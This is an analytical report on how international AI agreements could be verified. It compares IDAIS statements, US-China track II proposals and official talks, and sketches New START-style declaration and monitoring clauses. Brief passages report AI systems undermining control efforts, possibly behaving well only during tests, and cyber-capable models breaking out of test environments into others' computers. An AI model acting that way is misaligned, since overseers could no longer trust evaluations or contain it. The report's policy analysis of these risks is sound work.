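| Specialists by listed job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
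| Specialists if past technical work counts | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Specialists if diplomats and scholars close to the field count too | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 |

AI researchers and their close colleagues were by far the largest group of signatories but not always a majority, so the usual description of the signatories as mostly machine learning scientists is slightly inaccurate. They made up 58 per cent of the signatories at Ditchley and in Beijing, but only 45 to 47 per cent in Venice and Shanghai. This group excludes five of the 32 scientists, who are better known for cryptography or computer security, or have worked on them at length. Of the 26 people who signed for the first time in Venice or Shanghai, 10 were scientists and 11 were officials or governance researchers.

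The lists contain some errors, but these don't affect the overall picture. Karine Perset, an official at the OECD, is also listed as a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, apparently because someone copied a line from a neighbouring entry. One version of the IDAIS website lists Conor McGurk, co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, under the first two statements, which would add one name to each.

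A bigger limitation is that the lists of signatories omit some participants. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not on its list. Ya-Qin Zhang is missing from the Venice list, although IDAIS names him among the scientists who met there. An engineer or a former negotiator could also have advised the drafters without appearing on the lists.

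### The hard cases

Going by their listed jobs, none of the 58 signatories is a verification specialist, but several have done important work in the relevant fields.

Yao is the most striking case because he helped to invent the kind of assumption about attackers that the IDAIS statements lack, and he is one of the four founders of IDAIS and signed all of the statements. Apart from his work on joint computation between parties who distrust each other, he and Danny Dolev published a paper in 1983 that described an attacker with complete control of a network. The attacker can read, block, alter and invent messages, but cannot break the encryption. Researchers still test security protocols against this "Dolev–Yao" attacker, which is probably the best-known adversary model in the field.

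Yao's model doesn't transfer directly to an AI treaty, though. It assumes that the machines at both ends of the connection can be trusted and that the danger lies between them. A government hosting an inspection owns the machine, the building and the power supply, so inspectors would have to worry about the machine itself first.

Two other signatories have worked on that problem. Dawn Song's group at Berkeley helped build Keystone, an open design for secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a processor that can prove to an outsider which program they are running. Ed Felten and colleagues at Princeton showed in 2008 that memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, and longer if cooled, so an attacker with physical access to a computer can recover its encryption keys. Felten signed only at Ditchley, and Song signed at Ditchley and in Beijing. Neither signed the Venice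 statement, which was the first to mention mechanisms on AI chips.

Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, has worked on cryptography and the security of distributed systems, and now directs Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Xu Wei of Tsinghua University, who signed in Shanghai, has worked on systems that let organisations compute jointly on their data without sharing it. If past work of this kind counts as expertise, every dialogue had two or three signatories familiar with adversary models.

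The diplomats' experience of verification is harder to judge. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side in April 2003 when China, the United States and North Korea met in Beijing to discuss the North Korean nuclear programme. The larger talks that followed broke down in 2008 over how to verify what North Korea had declared, but by then she was ambassador in London. Dan Baer was the American ambassador from 2013 to 2017 to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose member states exchange data on their armed forces and admit one another's inspectors. That post brought him closer to inspections than most of the others on the list, though he headed a diplomatic mission and was not an inspector.

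Robert Trager, a political scientist, and Isabella Duan and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum have studied verification but not practised it. Including these three and the two diplomats would bring the total to ten, or about one signatory in six. A broader count could also include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed in Venice as president of the Carnegie Endowment, because he has led institutions with large arms control programmes.

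The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. Cryptography and computer security had some representation at every meeting. But as far as their public careers show, none of the signatories had worked as a weapons inspector or treaty scientist, negotiated the verification provisions of an arms control treaty, or designed tamper-resistant chips professionally.

### Scoring the statements

The next table compares the five IDAIS statements, including the one from London, on the six questions that a verification provision has to cover. "Home" means the scientists gave an answer that applies to a government checking companies in its own country. "General" means they raised the matter at the international level but without details an inspector could use. "Specific" means negotiators could put the wording in an agreement nearly unchanged.

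| Question | Ditchley | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the limit? | General | Specific | Specific | General | General |
| What does each party declare? | Home | Home | General | Home | None |
| What do inspectors measure? | Home | Home | General | Home | Home |
| Who inspects, and with what access? | Home | General | General | General | Home |
| Would they catch a violation in time? | None | None | None | None | None |
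| How are secrets protected and disputes settled? | None | None | General | None | None |

These ratings are judgements, and another reader might move several of them by a step. The two "Specific" ratings are probably the most generous. At Ditchley the scientists asked governments to define red lines but did not list any. The Beijing statement listed five, and in Venice the scientists referred back to that list. Negotiators could copy most of the five into a treaty article, but not the ban on AI systems that "unduly" increase their power. The Biological Weapons Convention is similar, with a broad prohibition and no inspectors.

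Other researchers have found the Beijing wording specific enough to build on. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a technical paper on the risk from AI systems that carry out AI research, cites the scientists' red line on self-improvement as one response to that risk.

The Beijing statement does not use the word "verification", but the scientists did propose a penalty. IDAIS records that countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met a common standard. The scientists expected this to succeed in "effectively preventing development and deployment of systems that breach red lines", which seems far too optimistic. An audit of regulations shows what a country requires of its companies, but a government with excellent regulations could still run a secret project of its own. A military laboratory that sells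 nothing abroad would also lose little from being shut out of foreign markets.

Six months later, the Venice statement mentioned verification about ten times. It proposed an international body that would first get states to adopt minimum measures such as registering models. Over time, the body could set standards for verification methods and use them to enforce national safety rules, again with loss of market access as a possible penalty. The drafters also hoped that states might later check each other's declarations of significant training runs, the closest any of the statements comes to describing declarations from one state to another. The statement didn't define "significant" or specify what a declaration should contain.

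The Venice text also includes a right of access, but only for domestic auditors. IDAIS records that these auditors should have "sufficient access to developers' staff, systems and records" to verify what a developer claims. The text gives no such right to anyone who might check a foreign government.

The drafters' longer-term methods included software audit trails and mechanisms on AI chips, but they did not say what evidence from either would distinguish a state that complies from one that cheats. An audit trail is a log of what a program did, and an inspector can trust it only as far as the machine that wrote it. A chip mechanism might report the chip's location, count its calculations or stop the chip from running without a licence, and each of these functions would support a different agreement.

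Futurism, a technology news site, found the Venice statement strong on what needed to be done and relatively vague about the risks themselves. The statement's long list of proposed institutions and methods would impress a general reader more than someone who has to send an inspector to a data centre.

The timing row is empty for every statement, and this result is the least likely to depend on who does the scoring. The Venice text proposes early-warning thresholds, but they are meant to show when a model is becoming dangerous, not when a government is violating an agreement. Timing matters a great deal for AI because a large training run may take months, which gives inspectors a chance to notice it, but once the run is over, someone can copy the finished model to another building within hours. Annual inspections would probably uncover a violation long after anyone could do anything about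 it. A statement could have partly filled this gap by calling for methods to detect an undeclared training run before it ends.

In London, the scientists used "verification" in two other senses. In the English text that Tsinghua AIR published, they recommended "identity verification" for people who want access to powerful models and "formal verification" of software, which means proving mathematically that code does what its designers intended. They also wanted each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models, with early access for the relevant authorities. If each government tests only its own country's models, other governments have to trust its results. The proposal that countries share information about cyber threats is a confidence-building measure.

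### What "verifiable" adds in Shanghai

The Shanghai statement calls for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and is the only one that requires the red lines themselves to be verifiable. The Venice statement describes verification between states as something that research might one day make possible.

This is a stronger demand, and it could be useful in a negotiation, because a delegation that accepted it could object to any proposed red line that nobody knew how to verify. But the scientists said less about how to meet it than they had in Venice. Alongside the red lines, IDAIS lists safety evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring before and after a model's release, all of which are forms of system verification.

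Deception by AI systems, the subject of the Shanghai meeting, makes verification harder. The scientists wrote that some systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine efforts to control them. If that is right, a clean test result may only mean that the model behaved well during the test. An inspector from a rival state would have to rule out both that the host government supplied the wrong model and that the right model is hiding what it does in ordinary use.

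For these reasons, the word "verifiable" in the Shanghai statement is probably less informative about verification than the cautious sentences in the Venice statement. It sets a goal without specifying the means. An agreement that limited chips or computing power would avoid part of the problem, because a chip doesn't behave differently under inspection, as an AI model might, although its owner might tamper with it.

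### Two later texts by scientists

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a new edition of the Singapore research agenda published in July 2026, keeps the previous year's section on verification under the same heading. That section still uses the word in the engineering sense, which is reasonable in a research agenda for building trustworthy systems. But a scientist and a negotiator could both endorse "more research on verification" and expect different work.

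The open letter that scientists published on 13 October 2026 is a better comparison because it proposes a physical restriction. It addresses AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. Several companies had disclosed that such models had broken out of poorly isolated test environments and into other organisations' computers. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* that the letter recommends strong isolation in the short term, including "airgapping (disconnecting from the internet)".

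The signatories also wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. They argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), a Reuters report.

The letter does fairly well on two of the six questions. It specifies a limit (no connection to the internet) and, almost by accident, something inspectors can observe. They can trace the cables that leave a room, look for wireless equipment and watch for traffic. A network tap that records nothing for a month would be fairly good evidence that the machines in that room had stayed offline. It would not reveal a second copy of the model in another building, and the letter doesn't address that problem or the questions about timing and disputes. The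 letter is also about careless companies and wasn't meant as a way for states to catch each other cheating.

The scientists' proposal comes from ordinary computer security, where disconnecting a dangerous machine is a long-established measure. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Models that stay connected need some freedom to act, and the letter leaves AI researchers and cybersecurity specialists to work out together how much, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek report.

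At least one signatory had already worked on a problem close to treaty verification. In 2021, Nicolas Papernot, who co-leads the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, helped develop a method for developers to prove that they trained a model the way they claim, by saving intermediate versions of it. He and others later showed how someone could forge such a proof. There is no public indication that he wrote any part of the letter, so its precision is only weak evidence that specialists make texts more specific.

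The letter is also evidence that a specific text can attract many signatures. About 400 people had signed when it appeared, and InfoCom counted 499 names six days later, while the Shanghai statement had 32. But people who disagree with an open letter don't sign it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign, and he regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. A dialogue participant who has flown in for three days and discussed every paragraph is in a better position to ask for a change.

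### The same people in different texts

Groups may say different things about verification because they differ in knowledge, purpose or political position, and comparing the groups doesn't show which. Comparing what the same person has signed or written on different occasions helps, because most of what that person knows stays the same.

Trager signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, and the Venice statement is the most specific of the three about verification. He signed it ten months before his institute published the long report on verification that he co-wrote. He signed the Beijing statement before the report came out too, and the Shanghai statement shortly afterwards. If the knowledge of individual participants determined how specific a statement was, the Shanghai statement should have been the most specific about verification.

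Fu Ying, Baer, Duan and Siddiqui also signed both the Venice and Shanghai statements, as did Yao. All five of the diplomats and scholars closest to arms control therefore signed the IDAIS statement with the most about verification and a later one with less. The main change among the technical specialists was that Lam signed only in Venice and Xu only in Shanghai. This swap is unlikely to explain the difference. The agenda is a more likely explanation, since verification had its own session in Venice, whereas the Shanghai meeting was about deception.

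Hinton, Bengio and Hadfield signed both the Shanghai statement and the October letter. The Shanghai statement called for verifiable red lines without saying what inspectors would look at. Fifteen months later, the three supported a demand for which someone could check compliance by following a cable. Their profession had not changed in between, though they may have learned something, and the break-ins of 2026 gave them a concrete problem to solve.

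This counts against the simplest composition view, in which scientists write vaguely because of who they are. It is weaker evidence against the view that specialists would help. Trager was one of 32 signatories in Shanghai, and he studies politics, not chips. He could rely on 26 co-authors for the technical parts of his institute's report, but very few of them were in Shanghai to support him if another participant asked whether a method would work. It is also unclear whether he helped draft the statement, or suggested more detail and gave way.

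Earlier drafts of the Shanghai statement would be much better evidence than the published text. If a draft proposed that inspectors count chips and a participant with ties to a government had the sentence removed, the reason was political. If participants dropped the sentence because nobody present could defend it, an engineer or a former inspector might have saved it. If no draft mentioned anything similar, even with Trager and Duan there, the organisers could have changed more by putting verification back on the agenda than by inviting one more specialist.

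## What dialogues of security experts and former officials produce

If machine learning scientists leave out verification because they know little about it, people who have spent their careers on national security should be more likely to include it. The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University is probably the best available test of this. In September 2026 two of its participants proposed a hotline for accidents and fairly precise limits on military AI. The published account of their proposals includes no way for either country to check whether the other is complying.

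### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), two teams of national security technology experts meet regularly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They kept meeting through the pandemic and a change of American president.

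The speakers listed by Brookings (2025) for a public event in January 2025 give an idea of the membership. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, and Jacquelyn Schneider runs war games at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. The Chinese speakers were Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, and Dong Ting, whose argument for verifiable safety came up earlier. These speakers are closer to arms control than most IDAIS signatories, but judging by their public careers, none is a verification specialist.

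The Berggruen Institute backs both dialogues, and Fu Ying, who signed two of the IDAIS statements, is the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre. The dialogues differ more in how they work than in who takes part. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have had seven years, and members often publish essays under their own names, so they don't need 30 people to agree on every sentence. In one earlier set of essays, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson wrote for the American side. Her Chinese counterpart, Xiao, took up her idea of ranking the risks of military AI and called it a constructive place to start.

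Ryan Hass, who has taken part throughout, told Brookings that progress is "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and others that achieve a lot. David Edelman described a relationship based on mutual interest, with no trust between the governments. One might expect a group that starts from distrust to think about cheating early.

### The proposals of September 2026

Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, published an American and a Chinese view together in *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026). They worried that one country's AI system might interfere with the other's nuclear command network, or launch a cyberattack, and leave the other government minutes to decide whether it was under deliberate attack.

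Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Jiang would draw red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both governments could use the phrase while giving their machines very different amounts of freedom.

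Jiang's hotline would connect the two militaries and deal only with AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. With a hotline, the first government could say that the response was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

The table rates these proposals, as Reuters reported them, on the scale used for the IDAIS statements.

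| Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is the limit? | Specific | AI may not decide to use nuclear weapons or start an attack on nuclear command systems |
| What does each party declare? | None | The hotline carries messages after an incident, not regular declarations |
| What do inspectors measure? | None | The proposals name no observable |
| Who inspects, and with what access? | None | The proposals include no inspectors |
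| Would they catch a violation in time? | None | The hotline is for explaining incidents, not for detecting violations |
| How are secrets protected and disputes settled? | General | Governments could use the hotline to discuss whether an attack was deliberate |

The rating for the limit is somewhat generous, since the limit depends on a phrase that the two sides have not defined together. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the American and Chinese teams had worked on a shared glossary of AI terms but had not finalised a version that both accepted. The Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", while the Americans did not use the term. A year later, Jiang was still asking for a definition. Even without agreed definitions, this group is more alert to the need for them than the IDAIS drafters.

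These results count against the simple composition view. People much closer to arms control than the average IDAIS signatory specified the limit and the line of communication more precisely, but they offered no more on verification than the scientists had. The need for signatures can't explain this, because each author wrote separately. Lack of time is not a good explanation either.

The subject they chose explains more, because outsiders can't easily check how much control a human has over an attack. Suppose both governments promised that an officer would approve every cyberattack on the other's infrastructure. One country's officer studies the evidence for forty minutes and sometimes refuses, while the other's has ten seconds to press a button after a machine picks the target. The victim sees the same network traffic in both cases. An inspector could ask for the approval records, but the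 attacker's government keeps them and could rewrite them. Neither government is likely to let a foreigner examine its nuclear command system. A shared definition would settle whether the ten-second button was allowed, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a country was using such a button.

A defender of the composition view can reply that Sisson and Jiang are strategists, and that a treaty scientist might have found something to measure or proposed a different limit. The comparison cannot rule that out, but verification was already a familiar idea in their circle, which includes Dong. Edelman doubts that the most obvious candidate for an inspecting body, an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, would work. Delegates at a UN conference in Geneva had told him that the world needed one. He told Brookings that a single international home for these problems was "a tall order", since such organisations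 may be even slower than national governments. He also pointed out that private companies invented AI, so no state has a monopoly on it.

### Kimmel's survey

Former officials may also leave verification out because they don't expect governments to agree to it. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, produced some evidence on this in 2026 during a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He published it in September, shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington.

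Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in track II work on AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for an official US–China dialogue on AI safety. The former officials had taken part in government talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility was the chance that a dialogue between the governments could make meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks have failed. Value was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

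Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, but they differed on how feasible it was. The former officials put only two topics above 50 per cent feasibility: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

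Kimmel then combined feasibility and value. Four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

He explains that the first three topics did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align. These topics also require little verification between states, since the feared offender is a terrorist or criminal rather than the other government.

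Kimmel's text names five of the twelve topics, and it is unclear whether verification was among the other seven. He took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025). If verification was on the list, the former officials rated its feasibility at 50 per cent or less, and it did not reach the combined top four. Otherwise, the survey provides no direct evidence of how either group regards it.

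The sample is also very small, with thirteen people and no former Chinese officials. If one of the seven officials had rated a topic two points higher, the group's average would have risen by nearly 0.3 on a five-point scale. That could easily push a borderline topic past 50 per cent, and Kimmel doesn't explain how he converted the ratings into percentages. The officials were all professional contacts of his, and he found the second group through contacts and referrals. Former colleagues may well share his outlook. People who join unofficial dialogues presumably believe that talking helps, so their optimism may be a reason they joined rather than something they learned there.

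The ranking of individual topics is therefore weak evidence. The direction of the gap is slightly stronger evidence because it appeared on almost every topic, though the same thirteen people gave all the ratings. It also fits Kimmel's account of his own experience. If the gap is real, bringing former negotiators into a dialogue of scientists could make the resulting text less ambitious. They might improve a clause on inspections, or they might advise the others to drop it.

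### Why practitioners favour confidence-building measures

Much of this caution comes from promises that nobody could enforce. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments agreed not to support cyber theft of trade secrets with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. The agreement was short-lived, and Kimmel notes that neither side trusts the other to judge "intent". A promise to keep AI under human control has the same defect, because it also depends on what happened inside someone else's organisation.

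Many practitioners therefore recommend confidence-building measures. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan, who studies cyber conflict, argues that the current official talks should be judged by that standard. She does not count them as arms control because they would not hold back either country's AI companies or change which country is ahead, and they include no enforcement or verification. They could still make the two governments less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. The absence of limits presumably makes the talks more attractive to both governments, since each regards AI as a source of military power.

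The clearest argument for doing without verification is in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026). They propose that officials exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks without bargaining, and that each government adopt whatever it finds useful for its own reasons. Their precedent is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By their account, each side had already concluded that handing the decision to a machine was a bad idea, neither made its restraint conditional on the other's, and they negotiated only when and how to announce the statement.

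If that is right, verification would have added little, because a government that would keep a promise even if its rival broke it doesn't need to inspect the rival. Most of the topics that did well in Kimmel's survey involve promises of this kind. The argument fails when restraint could put a country at a disadvantage. A country that paused a large training run would lose ground if its rival secretly continued, so it would want a way to check. MacCarthy and Schonander avoid this problem by leaving such limits out of the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they criticise, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Any such agreement would raise all six questions.

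Experienced negotiators seem to favor the more modest approach for now. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings discussion in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need, and he preferred standards, principles and guidelines. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", in which each side starts by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public.

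Nuclear experts have their own reasons to look beyond treaties. New START is no longer in force, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, 2026) concludes that rebuilding the treaty system of the superpower era is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers". The Perry World House researchers hope that concern about AI will make new, less formal kinds of nuclear cooperation possible. An arms control specialist who joined an AI dialogue today might therefore have less faith in inspections than the scientists had.

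Simple confidence-building measures have failed too. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a telephone line set up for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks this was predictable because, she wrote, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days, as The Straits Times reports. Such a delay would be too long for Jiang's hotline, which is meant for emergencies that last minutes.

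Even a well-run hotline can create a small need for verification. If a government's AI agent attacked a power station, that government could call to say it was an accident even if it had ordered the attack. The call would reassure the other side only if it already trusted the caller or could check the claim independently.

Such measures can also develop into stricter ones. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, European countries, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and to accept inspectors from one another without a right of refusal. The document limited no weapons and called its provisions confidence- and security-building measures. The INF Treaty, with far more intrusive inspections, followed a year later. Political change in Moscow explains much of this progress, so it would be unwise to expect an AI hotline to lead to inspections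 as quickly.

### The official talks

The delegations to the first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, were mismatched. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the Americans had no technical counterparts and their expertise was of little use. The Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

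Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again. American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American proposal for a system for notifying each other of AI incidents came up when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the Washington summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

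Besides lacking verification, the channel was far from complete. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

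It is doubtful whether the exchange due by November took place in the form the announcement suggested. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety, and Trump declared his opposition to "globalist" regulation of AI, according to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The leaders clearly discussed AI, but press reports up to 21 November mention no separate session of the dialogue.

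Bessent did announce one result, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This resembles what Sisson and Jiang had proposed two months earlier, though it could equally have come from the 2024 nuclear statement. It also has the weakness Jiang warned about. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", so an officer given ten seconds to press a button might satisfy the agreement. On the six questions, the agreement offers only a general limit.

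Neither government appears to have named the head of its delegation. Bessent has been the public face of the American effort, and a rumour in July said that Cai Qi, one of the seven most senior leaders of the Communist Party, would lead for China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a single institution with the ability to evaluate AI models, authority over national security and the other skills the talks require. The Chinese foreign ministry has made AI a formal responsibility of its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons. Washington has no equivalent office. If Beijing sends that department and Washington sends the officials who negotiate tariffs, the mismatch of 2024 could recur in reverse, with most of the arms control expertise on the Chinese side.

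## What each kind of specialist adds to a verification proposal

Negotiators from that department could do little with most of the IDAIS Venice statement, but they could start with its phrase "declarations of significant training runs", which refers to declarations that states might one day verify. A negotiator, a hardware engineer and a cryptographer would each supply a different part of the detail this phrase lacks, and each would create work for the other two.

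### Definitions, quotas and a place to complain

A negotiator would probably begin by replacing "significant" with a specific number of arithmetic operations, such as the 10²⁶ used in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Otherwise, the two governments might discover only during a dispute what each had meant by the word.

A run of that size takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, about 40 per cent of the advertised maximum of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. A developer who wants to finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) therefore needs about 29,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts. A building like that is hard to overlook, but the developer could use fewer, faster chips as newer models come out, or spread the work over ten sites of 2,900 chips each.

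The term "training run" also needs a definition. Without one, a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, rename the model and continue training it. The Californian law adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, and a treaty could do the same. The negotiators would still have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate training data with other models.

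New START shows how specific such definitions have to be. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010), and its ten-year term could be extended by at most five years, so it ended in February 2026. Under the treaty itself (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*), the parties counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile but always counted one for each bomber. The U.S. Department of State's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have credited every bomber with zero.

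Both rules would be useful for AI. The parties could count the operations that a declared training run actually uses. If a data centre is used to answer customers' questions but could switch to training overnight, it is more like a bomber, and the parties might count the operations its chips could perform in 100 days.

The negotiators of New START added a third limit, which capped each party at 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether or not they were in service. Without it, a party could have stockpiled empty launchers and loaded them as soon as it left the treaty. A party to an AI agreement could similarly stockpile chips in a warehouse and start using them as soon as it left.

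They also settled when a weapon began to count under the treaty. A missile counted once it left the factory, and a silo counted once workers first closed its door. Each side gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which helped the other side track it by satellite. A training run has no comparable physical event, but an agreement could cover it once it had used 1 per cent of the threshold, which takes one day in the example.

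New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. START I had allowed 28, but under New START inspectors could do in one visit to a base what had previously taken two. The State Department's analysis shows how closely the negotiators regulated access. The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice before its team landed, but usually named the site only after the team arrived. Each side had a list of up to 300 inspectors, and the host could reject a name only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal conviction. Neither side could carry out two inspections at once on the other's territory. The host could temporarily exempt a base, for instance during an unrelated military operation, if it explained why.

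These quotas would be far too low for an AI agreement. Eighteen visits a year is about five during a 100-day training run. If a country declares 50 data centres and inspectors choose among them at random, they have about a 10 per cent chance of visiting a given site during the run. Missiles stay in service for decades, so inspectors who miss one this year may find it next year, but a training run can begin and end between visits to a site. The negotiator therefore has to ask for some form of continuous monitoring, and needs an engineer to work out which form.

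Finally, a verification proposal needs a forum where parties can raise complaints. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission met at least twice a year, and either side could call a session and raise any question. The commission could decide whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon. It could also change technical procedures without a formal amendment, which would matter even more for AI, where training methods change every few months. A party had 15 days to answer a request for a session, which is probably tolerable for a 100-day training run but not for much shorter ones.

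A first draft might read:

> Each party shall declare any training run that will use 10²⁶ operations or more, at least 30 days before it begins. The total includes all earlier computation that went into the same model. The declaration gives the site, the number of chips and the expected end date. Each party shall also declare every site with 1,000 or more AI chips, whatever their use.

The second duty exists because a party can lie by leaving something out. The example run would take about eight years at a single site with just under 1,000 chips.

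### A host who owns the building

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of such a declaration into separate tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the computation the host claims, and test whether it has the properties the rules require. They also have to establish that known data centres did nothing else and that there are no hidden ones. The draft clause needs all of these tasks except testing the model's properties.

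The obvious way to count operations is to have the chips do it. Some commercial processors have a feature called attestation, which uses a secret key the manufacturer put inside them to sign a statement about the software they are running. A cloud customer can use it to check that the operator has not altered the software, and it works quite well against a careless or mildly dishonest operator.

Treaty verification has to assume a stronger adversary, because the host government owns the machines. It can take a hundred chips to a laboratory, ruin most of them looking for a weakness, and use what it learns on the rest. Academic researchers with physical access have already defeated attestation on commercial chips, with much less money than a government has.

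The chip's manufacturer is also a problem, because American and Chinese inspectors would each have to trust the other country's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to check how a chip was designed and made, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software update also can't repair a malicious circuit once the chip is in use.

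An engineer who accepts all this will monitor the data centre's cables instead of relying on the chip. Cankaya and colleagues route all traffic between the data centre and the outside world through a gateway that contains network taps. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message that the host could use for hidden signals, and releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals nothing. It then computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the contents. Inspectors receive only the hashes.

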